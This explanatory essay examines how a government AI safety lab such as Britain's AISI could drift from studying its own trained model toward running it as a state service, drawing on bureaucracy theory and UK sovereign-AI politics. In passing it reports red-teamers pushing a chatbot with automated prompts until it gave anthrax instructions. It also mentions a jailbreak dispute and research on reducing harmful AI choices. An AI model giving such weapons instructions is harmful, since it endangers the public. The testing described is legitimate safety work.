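# Mission creep from safety research toward deploying a state-built AI model

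## What would mission creep look like in a government AI safety lab?

Mission creep is the gradual growth of an organisation's work beyond its original task, without any single decision to change that task. Journalists began using the phrase in the 1990s for military operations that started as relief work and drifted into fighting, and people now apply it to public bodies generally. A government AI safety lab is a public body whose stated purpose is to study and reduce the risks of advanced AI. Britain founded the first in November 2023, and other countries followed. These labs mostly examine models that companies have built. If a lab trained its own capable model for research, ministers and civil servants might want to use it, and the lab could gradually move from studying the model to running it for others.

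### What safety labs do, and what they train

Britain's lab is the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its mandate, meaning the tasks a public body is given by law, ministers or its founding documents, dates from the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). In that paper, ministers gave it three functions: testing advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies and academics. They also said that AISI is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe, and takes no responsibility for a company's decision to release one.

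AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which was also responsible for finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities. Those two jobs stayed with the science department when AISI began, so testing AI has been separate from spreading it through government since the institute's start. That separation is a weak barrier to mission creep, though, because AISI is a directorate of the same department and one minister oversees both sides.

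AISI now has over 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models. Much of their work is attacking those models. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives an eyewitness account of four of them bombarding a chatbot with automated prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax. The staff pass such findings to the companies, which try to fix the fault. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* lists three ways its research should have an effect, none of which is supplying AI to anyone: informing policymakers, turning findings into standards, and acting as an independent technical partner to AI companies.

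The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It started as the US AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in autumn 2026 was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name is in line with a September order in which President Trump told agencies to write "superintelligence" in place of "AI", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists tasks including voluntary testing agreements with developers, evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, assessments of foreign systems, and help with voluntary standards, but it does not list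 building a model.

The centre's recent activity fits that list. It agreed in May to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Partners also do some of the measuring. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a test of chemistry risks that the company Scale produced in October. The centre's budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's by the figures in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), is far too small to pay for a leading model.

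AISI's researchers help train models, but the models are small and someone else usually runs the training. The best-known case is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of AISI and the non-profit research group EleutherAI. It tested whether a language model would stay ignorant of dangerous biology if its training text left the subject out. The team trained several models from scratch, some on the full text and others on a filtered version. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained on 550 billion tokens, or word fragments. The researchers then trained the filtered models further on the missing biology, and the models resisted learning it for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens.

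Kyle O'Brien of EleutherAI led the training and filtering, and Stephen Casper of AISI led the attacks and the comparison with other safeguards, so calling these "AISI's models" is a little imprecise. The models would also have made poor assistants. The team stopped training soon after they passed 50% on a multiple-choice biology test, and skipped instruction tuning, the later stage that trains a text predictor to answer requests. The resulting models were weaker than other open models of similar size.

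A second project comes closer to the behaviour of deployed systems. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model behaves worse because its training text contains many stories about AI behaving badly. Three of the six authors worked at Geodesic Research, a research group, and one at AISI. The team trained models of the same size on data that differed only in what it contained about AI. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AI, which made up about 1% of the data, cut the share of harmful choices on the main test from 45% to 9%.

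Each run took about 20,000 hours of computing time on H100s, which are Nvidia data-centre chips. That is roughly 2 × 10²² operations, using a standard rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, which is over four hundred times as many.

AISI also trains other developers' models further, to bring out their full abilities before measuring them. But no public evidence shows that, by December 2026, any safety institute had trained a frontier model (one close to the most capable at the time) or deployed a model of its own, meaning offered it to people outside the research team for ordinary work. The posts on AISI's *Blog* up to late October describe tests, software tools, grants and research papers. This lack of evidence doesn't rule out a secret project. China's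 counterpart is also hard to classify, since it appears to be a network of existing institutions, some of which build large models in their other work.

Nobody has seen mission creep toward deploying a state-built model in a safety institute. The reasons for expecting it come from theories about public agencies and analogies with other laboratories.

A safety lab has reasonable scientific grounds for wanting to train its own model. AISI's researchers receive no information about how companies train their top models, The New York Times notes, so they can measure what a finished model does without learning why. Both of the studies above could isolate a cause because the researchers controlled the training data. Tice and colleagues also found that the effects of that data weakened but survived the later training that makes a model helpful and polite. O'Brien and colleagues want larger and more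 capable models for their next experiments, and a lab that owned one would not depend on companies' voluntary cooperation. But a lab might learn a good deal by starting from somebody else's open model, since Tice and colleagues still got most of the benefit when they changed the data only in the last tenth of a model's basic training. Neither team argues that a government should build a frontier model.

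### Creep, open decisions and takeovers

A lab could come to run a service without mission creep if its sponsor, meaning the minister, department or legislature that funds it and sets its mandate, openly decided that it should. Britain's government openly narrowed a lab's role when it turned the Taskforce into AISI and moved two of its jobs elsewhere. Parliament can question a minister about a decision like that, which has a date and a known author, but mission creep happens without any such decision to ask about.

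Another part of government might also take the lab over, and something like this may be happening in Washington. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press, in a story ABC News carried in November 2026, that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre also has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Critics fear that politicians could mute its findings, while others think that closeness to the president might bring it money and attention. On this account the pressure comes from above and concerns who controls the work, whereas mission creep can happen with the chain of command intact and everyone in the lab meaning well. The two are harder to tell apart when the reporting arrangement is informal, because nobody writes it down.

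Officials can also stretch a lab's mandate. The UK government allowed AISI to adjust its activities within its general mission, and suggested that it might build products for AI governance, such as secure ways to prompt or fine-tune AI systems with sensitive data. An official who wanted a secure chatbot for Whitehall could claim that this suggestion already covers it. The claim would be weak, because the same document leaves public-sector uses of AI to the department, but weak claims like this can be enough to expand a lab's mission.

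Two narrower terms describe what changes. Function creep occurs when a tool gains uses beyond the one its makers intended. In one harmless case, EleutherAI trained the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model as the baseline for a biosecurity study, and Tice and colleagues then used it as the baseline for their study of AI behaviour. Goal displacement occurs when an organisation begins to treat a means as an end. Suppose a lab lets two hundred officials use its model because records of real use would help it study failures. Its goal has been displaced if, two years later, managers report the number of active users every quarter and nobody reads the records.

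A lab's model may gain users while the lab stays focused on research. A lab may also lose that focus even if its model has no users, if the people who trained the model to study it begin to care mainly about how well it scores against commercial ones.

### Five stages of use

A lab might train a model for researchers to study, without promising to serve anyone else. The model might be a year or so behind the best commercial systems but able to hold a conversation. Its use could then widen in five stages.

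1. Object of study. Researchers train several versions that differ in one ingredient, compare them, and damage some on purpose. Nobody asks the model a question because they need the answer. If a version disappears overnight, an experiment is late.

2. Tool for lab staff. An engineer connects the model to the lab's internal chat system. Colleagues use it to sort the records of safety tests, some of which contain weapons information too sensitive to send to a company's servers. The reason is a good one, and for the first time somebody is annoyed when the model is down.

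3. Pilot in other departments. A policy team elsewhere in government hears about it from a seconded colleague and asks for fifty accounts, for twelve weeks, to summarise confidential case files. The lab writes a user guide and sets up a mailbox for questions.

4. Standing service for civil servants. The pilot has outlived several end dates. There are twenty thousand accounts, a help desk, a promise about hours of availability and a rota of engineers on call. Departments have built their own procedures around the model, so the lab must give notice before changing it.

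5. Service for the public or firms. Citizens put questions about benefits to the model on a government website, or small companies pay for access. The lab now has customers and complaints, and it competes with the developers whose products it tests.

Deployment in the strict sense begins at the third stage, but a lab whose press officers use the model to write letters has already moved beyond safety research. A lab may not go through every stage in order. A minister could move it from the first stage to the fifth with one announcement, or it could stay at the second indefinitely.

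The known institutes are at the first stage, and their models are too weak for anyone to want to deploy, which limits mission creep. In July 2026, AISI described how its engineers had used frontier models to search its research platform for security mistakes. To replace frontier models in such work, an in-house model would have to offer something they lack, such as secrecy or independence from a foreign supplier.

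A model without instruction tuning is nearly useless to an official. This is another barrier to deployment, but it is easier to remove. Researchers often don't need to add instruction tuning, but sometimes they do. Tice and colleagues trained their models on 2.15 million example conversations to learn whether the effects of early training would survive. A lab can therefore have a sound research reason to take the step that makes a model usable.

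Outsiders may also find it hard to tell the first stage from the third. In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* listed the American centre's projects, including studies of how much AI raises productivity and field tests of which systems people prefer in their real work. AISI has run a pilot study of workplace productivity with the government's Future of Work Unit. These studies are measurements, and they can use existing AI products. But if a lab used its own model in such a study and let participants keep their accounts afterward, it would be running a pilot service.

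### Three signs of drift

The first sign is that the lab gives new groups of users access to the model without a fresh decision by its sponsor. The test for each group is whether a dated document shows that the minister, department or legislature approved it. An email in which a senior official sounded pleased does not count. This sign distinguishes creep from an open change of mandate, but it does not measure scale, because the approval is missing whether there are fifty unauthorised accounts or fifty thousand.

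The shift of staff and computing power from research to support is a better measure of scale. It shows up in the share of chip-hours used to answer users' requests and the share of posts in user support, maintenance and on-call work. Even a small service that keeps 28 chips busy day and night uses about 20,000 chip-hours a month, as many as one training run like those of Tice and colleagues. Some of these resources may be going to research if the lab is studying how people use the model, so it matters whether anyone is analysing the records and publishing the results.

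The third sign is that the service becomes harder to switch off. At the first stage, switching it off would disrupt almost nothing. By the fourth, a shutdown would interrupt other departments' work, and they would need months of notice and a replacement. A lab can check for this by asking whether its researchers could retrain the model tomorrow with a deliberate flaw, to see whether their tests would find it. If they would have to consult the users first, the model is no longer mainly an object of study.

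## Why do public agencies enlarge their mandates, and when do they refuse to?

Economists and sociologists disagree about whether public agencies grow by nature. Some assume that officials gain from a larger budget, and so expect an agency to expand whenever its sponsor lets it. Others studied particular agencies and found managers who fought to avoid taking on new work. For a safety lab that has trained its own AI model, the disagreement affects whether one should expect pressure for deployment to begin with the lab's managers or with outsiders who want to use the model.

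### An agency that maximises its budget

The best-known economic account comes from the economist William Niskanen. In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), he listed things an official might want from the job, such as salary, reputation, power and the ability to change things. He argued that all of them increase with the agency's total budget, so even an official who cares mostly about the public interest will try to enlarge it. He also pointed out that agencies rarely sell their work by the unit. They offer a year's programme for a year's budget, which the sponsor must accept or reject as a whole.

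Niskanen expanded the theory in a 1971 book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*. Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, restate its equations. Let Q be the amount the agency produces. The most the sponsor will pay for it is

B(Q) = aQ − bQ²

where a is roughly the value of the first unit and b sets how fast further units lose value. Producing it costs at least

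C(Q) = cQ + dQ²

where c is roughly the cost of the first unit and d sets how fast further units become dearer. The agency knows both curves, while the sponsor knows only its own.

The agency looks for the largest budget that still covers its costs. That means aQ − bQ² must be at least cQ + dQ². Dividing both sides by Q gives a − bQ ≥ c + dQ, so the most the agency can produce is

Q = (a − c)/(b + d).

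The sponsor would do best to stop where the last unit is worth exactly what it costs. The last unit is worth a − 2bQ and costs c + 2dQ, and these are equal when

Q = (a − c)/(2(b + d)),

which is half as much. The agency can go so far past this point because the early units are worth more than they cost, and it spends that surplus on later units that are worth less than they cost.

Sometimes demand sets the limit instead. The sponsor's willingness to pay stops rising at Q = a/(2b), so going further would shrink the agency's budget. This demand limit is the lower of the two when d < b − 2bc/a, which tends to happen when production is cheap. The agency then collects more than it needs and can waste the difference.

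Suppose, for example, that Q counts thousands of civil servants with accounts on a lab's model, that money is in thousands of pounds a year, and that a = 100, b = 1, c = 40 and d = 1. The lab provides 60/2 = 30 units, or 30,000 accounts, well below the demand limit of 50. Its budget and costs are both £2.1 million. The efficient number is 60/4 = 15 units, or 15,000 accounts, which would be worth £1,275,000 to the sponsor and cost £825,000, a gain of £450,000. At 30,000 accounts the sponsor loses that entire gain, and the last thousand accounts are worth about £41,000 but cost about £99,000.

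Suppose cheaper chips reduce c to 20 and d to 0.2. The lab could then afford nearly 67,000 accounts, but demand limits it to 50,000. Its budget is £2.5 million and its costs are £1.5 million, so it has £1 million left over.

If Q measured experiments or published evaluations instead of accounts, the same equations would describe a lab that does too much research, which nobody would call mission creep. Niskanen's theory concerns how much an agency produces, so explaining a new kind of work requires another assumption. Plausibly, ministers tire of safety reports faster than of a useful service. The fortieth evaluation of the year may be worth little to a minister, while each department that gets accounts adds a new group of satisfied officials. A lab that wanted a bigger budget would then expand the service. It would already have paid to train the model out of its research money, so it could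 offer the service for the cost of chips, maintenance and support.

### How the sponsor buys

Niskanen's result holds only if the lab can make an all-or-nothing offer. Friedman explains in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* that the agency has to find the largest output whose cost is just below its value to the sponsor, and then exaggerate what any smaller output would cost. In the example, 15,000 accounts would cost £825,000 and are worth £1,275,000 to the sponsor, so the lab would have to convince the minister that they would cost at least £1,275,000.

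Miller and Moe think Niskanen's model gives the agency too much power. A legislature that behaved as Niskanen assumes would tell the agency the most it would pay for each level of output and then let the agency choose. Niskanen explained this behavior by arguing that committees that value an agency's work unusually highly control its budget and give the full legislature only one option. Miller and Moe reply that appropriations committees have a reputation for frugality, and that if enthusiastic committees are the problem, the legislature deserves much of the blame.

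They keep Niskanen's curves and his budget-maximising official, but let the sponsor pay a flat price per unit. In one version, the sponsor first reveals how much it would buy at each price, and the agency uses this to pick the price that suits it. In the other, the sponsor keeps its demand hidden and makes the agency state how much it would supply at each price. The agency then does best to report its true average cost, because its budget at any given price is largest when it supplies as much as that price will cover. With the imaginary lab's numbers, the three arrangements give very different results.

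| How the sponsor buys | Accounts | Lab's budget | Sponsor's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing offer from the lab | 30,000 | £2,100,000 | £0 |
| Price per account, sponsor reveals its demand | 20,000 | £1,200,000 | £400,000 |
| Price per account, lab states its supply first | 15,000 | £825,000 | £450,000 |

The lab's motives are the same in every row, so a sponsor could halve the service just by changing how it makes the request. Conybeare (1984) disputes the benchmark in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*. He says that Miller and Moe used the wrong cost curve for a competitive market, which would produce where average cost equals the value of the last unit, or 20,000 accounts here. On his measure the all-or-nothing lab still produces too much, but the excess is 50% over the benchmark instead of 100%.

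A real sponsor could look up the price of a commercial chatbot, which would make it hard for a lab to exaggerate the cost of a similar one. The lab would have a stronger bargaining position if it offered a model with no obvious equivalent, such as one that runs on government machines and handles secret files. Niskanen expected agencies to promote their products this way, as a public "need" or a military "requirement" to be met whatever the cost.

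### What the tests found

The evidence that officials maximise budgets is weak. In 1975 Niskanen found that some merged agencies received more money than they would have done separately, which he took as a sign that size brings bargaining power. Conybeare prefers a test based on price elasticity, the percentage increase in the quantity a sponsor wants when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is below one, an agency would get a bigger budget by producing less, so a budget-maximiser should never be in that position. Conybeare reports a survey of studies with 19 estimates, only six of them above one. Most of the agencies were apparently producing more than would have maximised their budgets.

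Most of those studies covered local governments, where sponsors tend to know more about what they are buying than national sponsors do. A minister who funds an AI lab may know much less about its costs than a town council knows about the costs of refuse collection, so the result may not apply to such a lab.

*The Budget-maximizing bureaucrat* (Blais and Dion, 1991) collects studies of budget maximization by economists and political scientists. The studies gave fairly good support to the claim that officials usually ask for more money, but less to the claim that they benefit personally from getting it. Robert Young found little connection between an agency's growth and its officials' advancement. Another chapter, *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes* (Kiewiet, 1991), cites an estimate that public demand accounts for only about half of the growth of the public sector. Ambitious officials could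 be responsible for part of the other half, but so could many other factors, and the estimate doesn't show which ones were.

Julie Dolan's *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat?* (2002) compared the spending preferences of senior American federal executives with those of the public, and found that the executives wanted to spend less on most issues. But this is evidence about what officials think government in general should spend, and an official can favour lower spending elsewhere without favouring it for his or her own office.

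Niskanen (1996) revised his earlier assumption by replacing an agency's total budget with its discretionary budget, the money left over once it has covered its minimum costs. If the researcher running the imaginary lab wanted spare money for experiments, the best choice would be 15,000 accounts, provided that the sponsor still paid their full value. The service would bring in £1,275,000 and cost £825,000, leaving £450,000 a year for research. Even a lab head who found user support tedious might run a service just for that money. But this works only as long as the sponsor doesn't know the true costs, which an auditor could reveal.

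### Ageing, success and partners

Anthony Downs, another American economist, thought that officials had more varied motives. In *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964), he distinguishes "climbers", who want power, income and prestige, from "conservers", who want security and a quiet life. Others combine self-interest with loyalty. "Zealots" are loyal to a narrow policy, "advocates" to an organisation, and "statesmen" to society as a whole.

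Downs thought that zealots start many agencies and that agencies change as they age. In his account, they become more efficient, write more rules and widen the range of things they do, but they also begin to care more about preserving the organisation than about doing its job well. He thought the borders between agencies' policy territories are always unclear, and he expected each agency to defend and extend its own territory, partly to keep other agencies' decisions from disrupting its work.

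A young safety lab probably has plenty of zealots, in Downs's neutral sense, and they would have little patience with a project to summarise case files. In Downs's account, the danger would come later, when climbers and advocates run the lab and an existing model gives them an easy way to extend its territory. This process is slower than anything in Niskanen's equations. Downs's theory may also not fit a lab with a couple of hundred staff, because he defines a bureau as an organisation so large that its most senior people know fewer than half of the members, and the lab might be too small to qualify.

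One of Downs's "laws", which applies to agencies of any size, is that requests for a free service rise until they exhaust the agency's capacity to provide it. The agency then discourages people with delays and long forms. If a lab gave other departments free use of its model, a long waiting list would not prove that they needed it, because the list might be long mainly because the service was free. Yet a manager could take the same list to the Treasury as a reason to buy more chips.

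Success can also push an organisation into new work. The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, an American charity, raised money to fight polio through thousands of local chapters. In 1955, trials showed that Jonas Salk's vaccine worked. Two years later, the sociologist David Sills argued in *The Volunteers*, his study of the foundation, that it was likely to find another purpose because its members valued the organisation itself and knew how to run a national campaign. In 1958 the foundation announced that it would take on birth defects and other diseases.

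The foundation wasn't a case of mission creep, because it was a private charity and changed its goal in public. The parallel with a safety lab is also loose because nobody expects AI safety to be finished in the way that polio vaccination nearly was. The lab's model is more likely to become obsolete. Three years after training it, the researchers may have learned most of what they can from it about more advanced systems. The lab would still have the chips, the engineers and a model that works well enough for office tasks, and would be tempted to put them to use. On Sills's reasoning, the risk of deployment is highest when a research project ends, although a lab might think it has least to worry about then.

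The sociologist Philip Selznick described how an agency's aims can change without the agency growing. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) was a federal corporation that Congress created in 1933 to build dams and develop a poor part of the American South. It needed local support, so it ran its farm programme through the state agricultural colleges and their county agents, who were close to the better-off farmers. Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) showed that the TVA's agricultural staff came to defend these partners inside the organisation and opposed other federal agencies that worked on soil conservation or helped poorer farmers. He called this co-optation, in which an organisation brings outsiders into its decisions to protect itself and absorbs some of their aims.

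A lab could repeat this by setting up a board of user departments. Suppose the board asks for a model that refuses fewer requests and behaves the same way every month. Both changes are reasonable, and the lab's product manager puts them into next year's plan. The experiment the researchers wanted to run, retraining the model on altered data to see what would break, now has to wait. Selznick's theory requires that the lab need its users' support, not that anyone there want a bigger budget. It therefore explains what happens after deployment better than why deployment starts.

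### Agencies that turn work down

James Q. Wilson, an American political scientist, thought that economists had exaggerated agencies' appetite for growth. His *Bureaucracy* (1989) argues that executives usually care more about autonomy than about growth. By autonomy he meant a task that is clearly theirs, few rivals for it, and few outsiders telling them how to do it. Executives welcome more money if it doesn't reduce their autonomy, but they may not think it worth taking on an awkward task that would bring critics and competitors into the agency's affairs.

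The FBI, one of Wilson's cases, joined the war on drugs reluctantly, although drug cases could have brought it more money and agents. According to the Kirkus review of Wilson's earlier book *The Investigators*, J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director for nearly five decades, wanted to keep his agents away from temptation. An agent who took a dealer's bribe would have damaged the reputation on which the FBI's independence rested.

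Wilson also advised executives to look for work that nobody else is doing and to fight anyone who tries to take over their own. He told them to avoid tasks that differ much from the agency's core work or would divide its supporters, and to be wary of joint ventures. A chatbot for civil servants goes against nearly all of this advice. Commercial suppliers and government digital teams already do similar work, and running a help desk differs greatly from testing for dangerous abilities. AI companies that let the lab examine their unreleased models might hesitate to do so if it became a competitor, and a pilot is a joint venture with another department. The lab would also face a risk similar to that of the bribed agent, because if its own model gave an official disastrous advice, people would question its judgement of other models.

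In "Getting Down to Details", his review of Wilson's book for *Reason*, Niskanen complained that Wilson offered almost as many explanations as facts, and that Wilson's categories help only if one can tell in advance which category an agency belongs to. But he conceded that economic theories of bureaucracy try to explain the unusual market between governments and agencies, and that explaining a particular agency takes a good deal of information about it. That concession favours Wilson's approach for predicting how a single lab will behave.

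Patrick Dunleavy, a British political scientist, reached a similar conclusion while accepting the economists' premise that officials pursue their own interests. In *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991), he asked which officials gain when a budget grows. Many of the benefits, such as job security and more posts, go to the lower and middle ranks. The senior officials who would have to fight for the money already have good jobs, and much of any increase may go straight to contractors or other public bodies. But senior officials can improve the work itself. Dunleavy thought they prefer small, elite units close to political power, with interesting problems and congenial colleagues, and try to move routine operations elsewhere. He called this bureau-shaping.

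Dunleavy's chief example was a British reform called Next Steps. From 1988 the government moved operational work, such as paying benefits and licensing vehicles, out of the core of departments and into separate agencies with their own chief executives. The senior civil servants who remained could concentrate on policy. His theory predicts this arrangement, but it isn't clear that civil servants brought it about. Researchers who later interviewed senior officials concluded that politicians had driven the reform, and that Dunleavy had drawn too sharp a line between managing and advising, since some officials enjoy running things.

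A more recent survey, *The bureaucracy as an interest group*, notes that bureau-shaping can have varied outcomes. Top officials may provide too much in a field such as defence, and may cut too deeply or let queues form in welfare. The survey also notes that some organisations attract only people who believe in the mission. A safety lab comes close to this, because its researchers want to study dangerous systems and many could earn more at an AI company. If their work turned into fixing login problems, they could leave.

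### Where the push would come from

Wilson's and Dunleavy's accounts are better guides to a safety lab in its early years than Niskanen's. Both suggest that the lab's leaders would resist running a service. They might quote a high price for it, insist on more testing, or offer to hand the model to someone else. The model would then reach other departments only through outside pressure from a minister who orders its use, a budget office that wants visible results in return for funding the lab's chips, or civil servants who have seen a demonstration and keep asking for access.

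This applies mainly from the third stage of use onward. The first two stages need no outside pressure, because researchers have their own reasons to make the model helpful and to use it in their daily work. By the time an outsider asks for user accounts, the lab may have removed most of the technical obstacles itself, so its leaders would have to refuse a request that looks easy to grant.

Their resistance might also fail for reasons consistent with Wilson's account. If another department proposed to train its own state model, it would compete with the lab for the same engineers and chips. The lab's leaders might then offer to run a service simply to keep a rival from taking over the work. They would be accepting users to protect their autonomy, which is normally a reason to refuse them. A serious threat to the lab's budget could have a similar effect, as it did when the American nuclear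 weapons laboratories sought other work after the Cold War.

Internal resistance also depends on who works at the lab. A lab of 150 researchers that starts a pilot might hire ten people to support it. Those ten have chosen to run a service, and their jobs depend on its continuing. If the pilot grows and the lab hires forty more, some of them will become managers and join the meetings where the lab sets its priorities. They would be advocates in Downs's sense, loyal to the service and quite possibly good at running it. The researchers who object most strongly may have left by then. Outside pressure may therefore be necessary only at the beginning, because the lab's own staff would later argue for expansion.

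This sequence would leave evidence. If the lab's managers wrote the first proposal for outside accounts and asked for a larger budget, Niskanen's theory would be more plausible than it is now. If the proposal came from a minister's office or another department, and the lab replied with a list of difficulties, that would support Wilson and Dunleavy. A later proposal to expand the service would be weaker evidence, because by then the lab might have hired the people who wrote it.

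## How does the demand for a sovereign AI model reach a safety lab?

Sovereign AI is AI that a country can keep running under its own control if foreign suppliers or governments cut off access. British ministers wanted it before they had a safety lab. In April 2023 they set up a unit to build national AI capability and spread AI through public services. That unit became AISI, but by November ministers had given both jobs to someone else. Since July 2026 a new unit with much the same jobs has belonged to the same central office as AISI. A minister who wanted a state-built model could find people at AISI who know how to train one.

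### A taskforce that lost two of its jobs

On 24 April 2023, Rishi Sunak's UK government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are AI systems that learn from huge volumes of data and can do many different tasks. Ministers said in *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* that the money would build "sovereign" national capabilities so that public services could benefit from these models. The Taskforce would spend it on infrastructure and public-service procurement, and the first public-service pilots would start within six months.

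The Taskforce was due to reach the third of the five stages of use, pilots in other departments, by late October 2023. That was its mission, so it would not have been mission creep. But the word "procurement" suggests that ministers expected to buy models, and they did not commit the Taskforce to training one.

The plan also included safety, mostly as a means to adoption. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, said the Taskforce would prioritise safety and reliability so that the public and businesses would trust AI enough to use it. Nate Burnikell, now one of AISI's two directors, was the Taskforce's Head of Safety, according to his UK government biography, *Nate Burnikell*. His title suggests that safety was one of several branches of the work.

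Ian Hogarth became chair in June, and in September the unit became the Frontier AI Taskforce. In November AISI inherited its research and testing, while the science department (DSIT) kept the other two jobs. Markson (2023) wrote in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the government had created the Taskforce to build the first team inside a G7 government able to evaluate the risks of frontier models. Ministers had not mentioned such a team in April. Within seven months the Taskforce's job had changed to evaluating risks, and people were describing that as its original purpose.

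Here a body set up for capability and adoption moved by small steps toward studying risk, the opposite of the drift usually discussed. Only the last step was an open decision about its functions. The episode is some evidence against the idea that public bodies only ever add work, but the conditions were unusual. The government was about to host an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where a safety institute probably made a better announcement than a procurement programme, and DSIT was ready to take on the unwanted work.

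*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI, treats AISI's 2025 name change from "Safety" to "Security" as part of a wider shift among governments toward handling frontier AI as a national security matter. The change took AISI further from its origins in public-service adoption. It may also have made a British model slightly more attractive to AISI itself, because people who handle secret material have good reason to distrust a system that a foreign government can switch off.

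### The June cut-off

The American company Anthropic released its Fable 5 model on 9 June 2026. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick cited national security, and RUSI also points to a disagreement over a possible jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards). Anthropic withdrew both models from all its customers to avoid the difficulties of complying selectively.

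Coleman and Lawrence write in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* that British users lost access for three weeks. They say the controls also cut off AISI, even though it had been one of the few organisations to examine Mythos before release. Ministers publicly confirmed only the earlier testing, but AISI very likely did lose access, because the order applied to everyone who wasn't American and Anthropic then cut off everyone else too.

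A British model would not have solved AISI's main problem, because AISI wanted Fable 5 in order to study it. A British model could have replaced Fable 5 only as a tool for AISI's staff, so the cut-off gave AISI at most a modest reason to reach the second stage of use. Departments that depended on American models for ordinary work had a much stronger reason to want a British one.

The House of Lords debated the matter on 16 June. In the transcript, Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one peer says that Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply. Peers proposed new regulatory work for AISI. One wanted it to draw up red lines for AI systems used in Britain, including those the government uses, and another wanted it to have a legal power to delay or stop the launch of dangerous models. The call for a sovereign model came from Lord Tarassenko, a senior adviser to the Alan Turing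 Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and he wanted the Turing to lead the work. Nobody suggested that AISI should train or run a national model.

The minister who replied said sovereignty was instead about leverage over key parts of the value chain, which means supplying technologies that other countries cannot do without. On this view, Britain can manage without its own chatbot if American companies have to buy British chips. She put the government's investment at £1.6 billion, of which £500 million would go to British AI firms through a sovereign AI fund and £1.1 billion to a hardware plan. The hardware money included up to £400 million for buying new types of chip.

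The trade press also calls the second part a sovereignty plan, as in SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan*. The plan probably wasn't a response to the cut-off, because four days after Lutnick's order the minister was already describing it as announced.

Leverage may help a government bargain for the return of a model that Washington withdraws, but it doesn't give officials a model to process benefit claims with in the meantime. For that, they would need one that runs on machines under British control, which £1.1 billion of hardware spending doesn't supply by itself. One peer complained in the debate that the government had not defined sovereign AI clearly enough for anyone to see the way forward, which seems fair.

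Three weeks later, on 7 July, the Commons science committee made a similar complaint and called for an overarching plan for technological sovereignty, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026). The committee noted that the previous government had used a framework for deciding which technologies to own, develop with partners or simply have access to, and that Labour ministers never referred to it. Keir Starmer, the outgoing prime minister, had argued that a published list would reveal Britain's weaknesses to hostile countries. The MPs answered that secrecy was unlikely to hide anything from Russia or China and left British companies uninformed.

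The requests continued through the autumn. Technology executives asked for £20 billion of investment in sovereign AI (Woollacott, 2026, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*). The Council for Science and Technology, an official advisory body, warned that Britain risked becoming merely a "high-value AI customer" (Daws, 2026, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*). The council had sent its advice to the AI minister in July, and its aims included trusted access to leading models (EconoTimes, 2026, *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan*). A government gets such access by bargaining, so people who call for a sovereignty plan don't always want a national model.

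All these people addressed ministers, and none of them addressed AISI. But by then AISI had moved closer to the ministers concerned.

### Who shares an office with AISI

Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer in July 2026 and abolished DSIT. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reported that AI policy and dealings with AISI would go to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Three days later, ministers said in the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) that an AI Taskforce would direct the government's AI strategy and lead the adoption of AI across the public sector. The Taskforce would sit in a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which would also take over responsibility for AISI.

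The new Taskforce closely resembles the one of April 2023. Ministers modelled both on the unit that bought Britain's Covid vaccines, and gave both a direct line to the prime minister and a brief to transform public services. But AISI now exists as a separate unit, and nothing in the announcement puts it under the Taskforce's control.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) probably answers to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, though its website is out of date on this. In October its home page still described it as a directorate of DSIT. So did the footer of the page for *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which AISI's directors published on 30 November. DSIT no longer existed by then, and the Cabinet Office had been announcing AISI's appointments since September. Ministers haven't made clear whether anyone at the Taskforce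 supervises AISI's directors from day to day.

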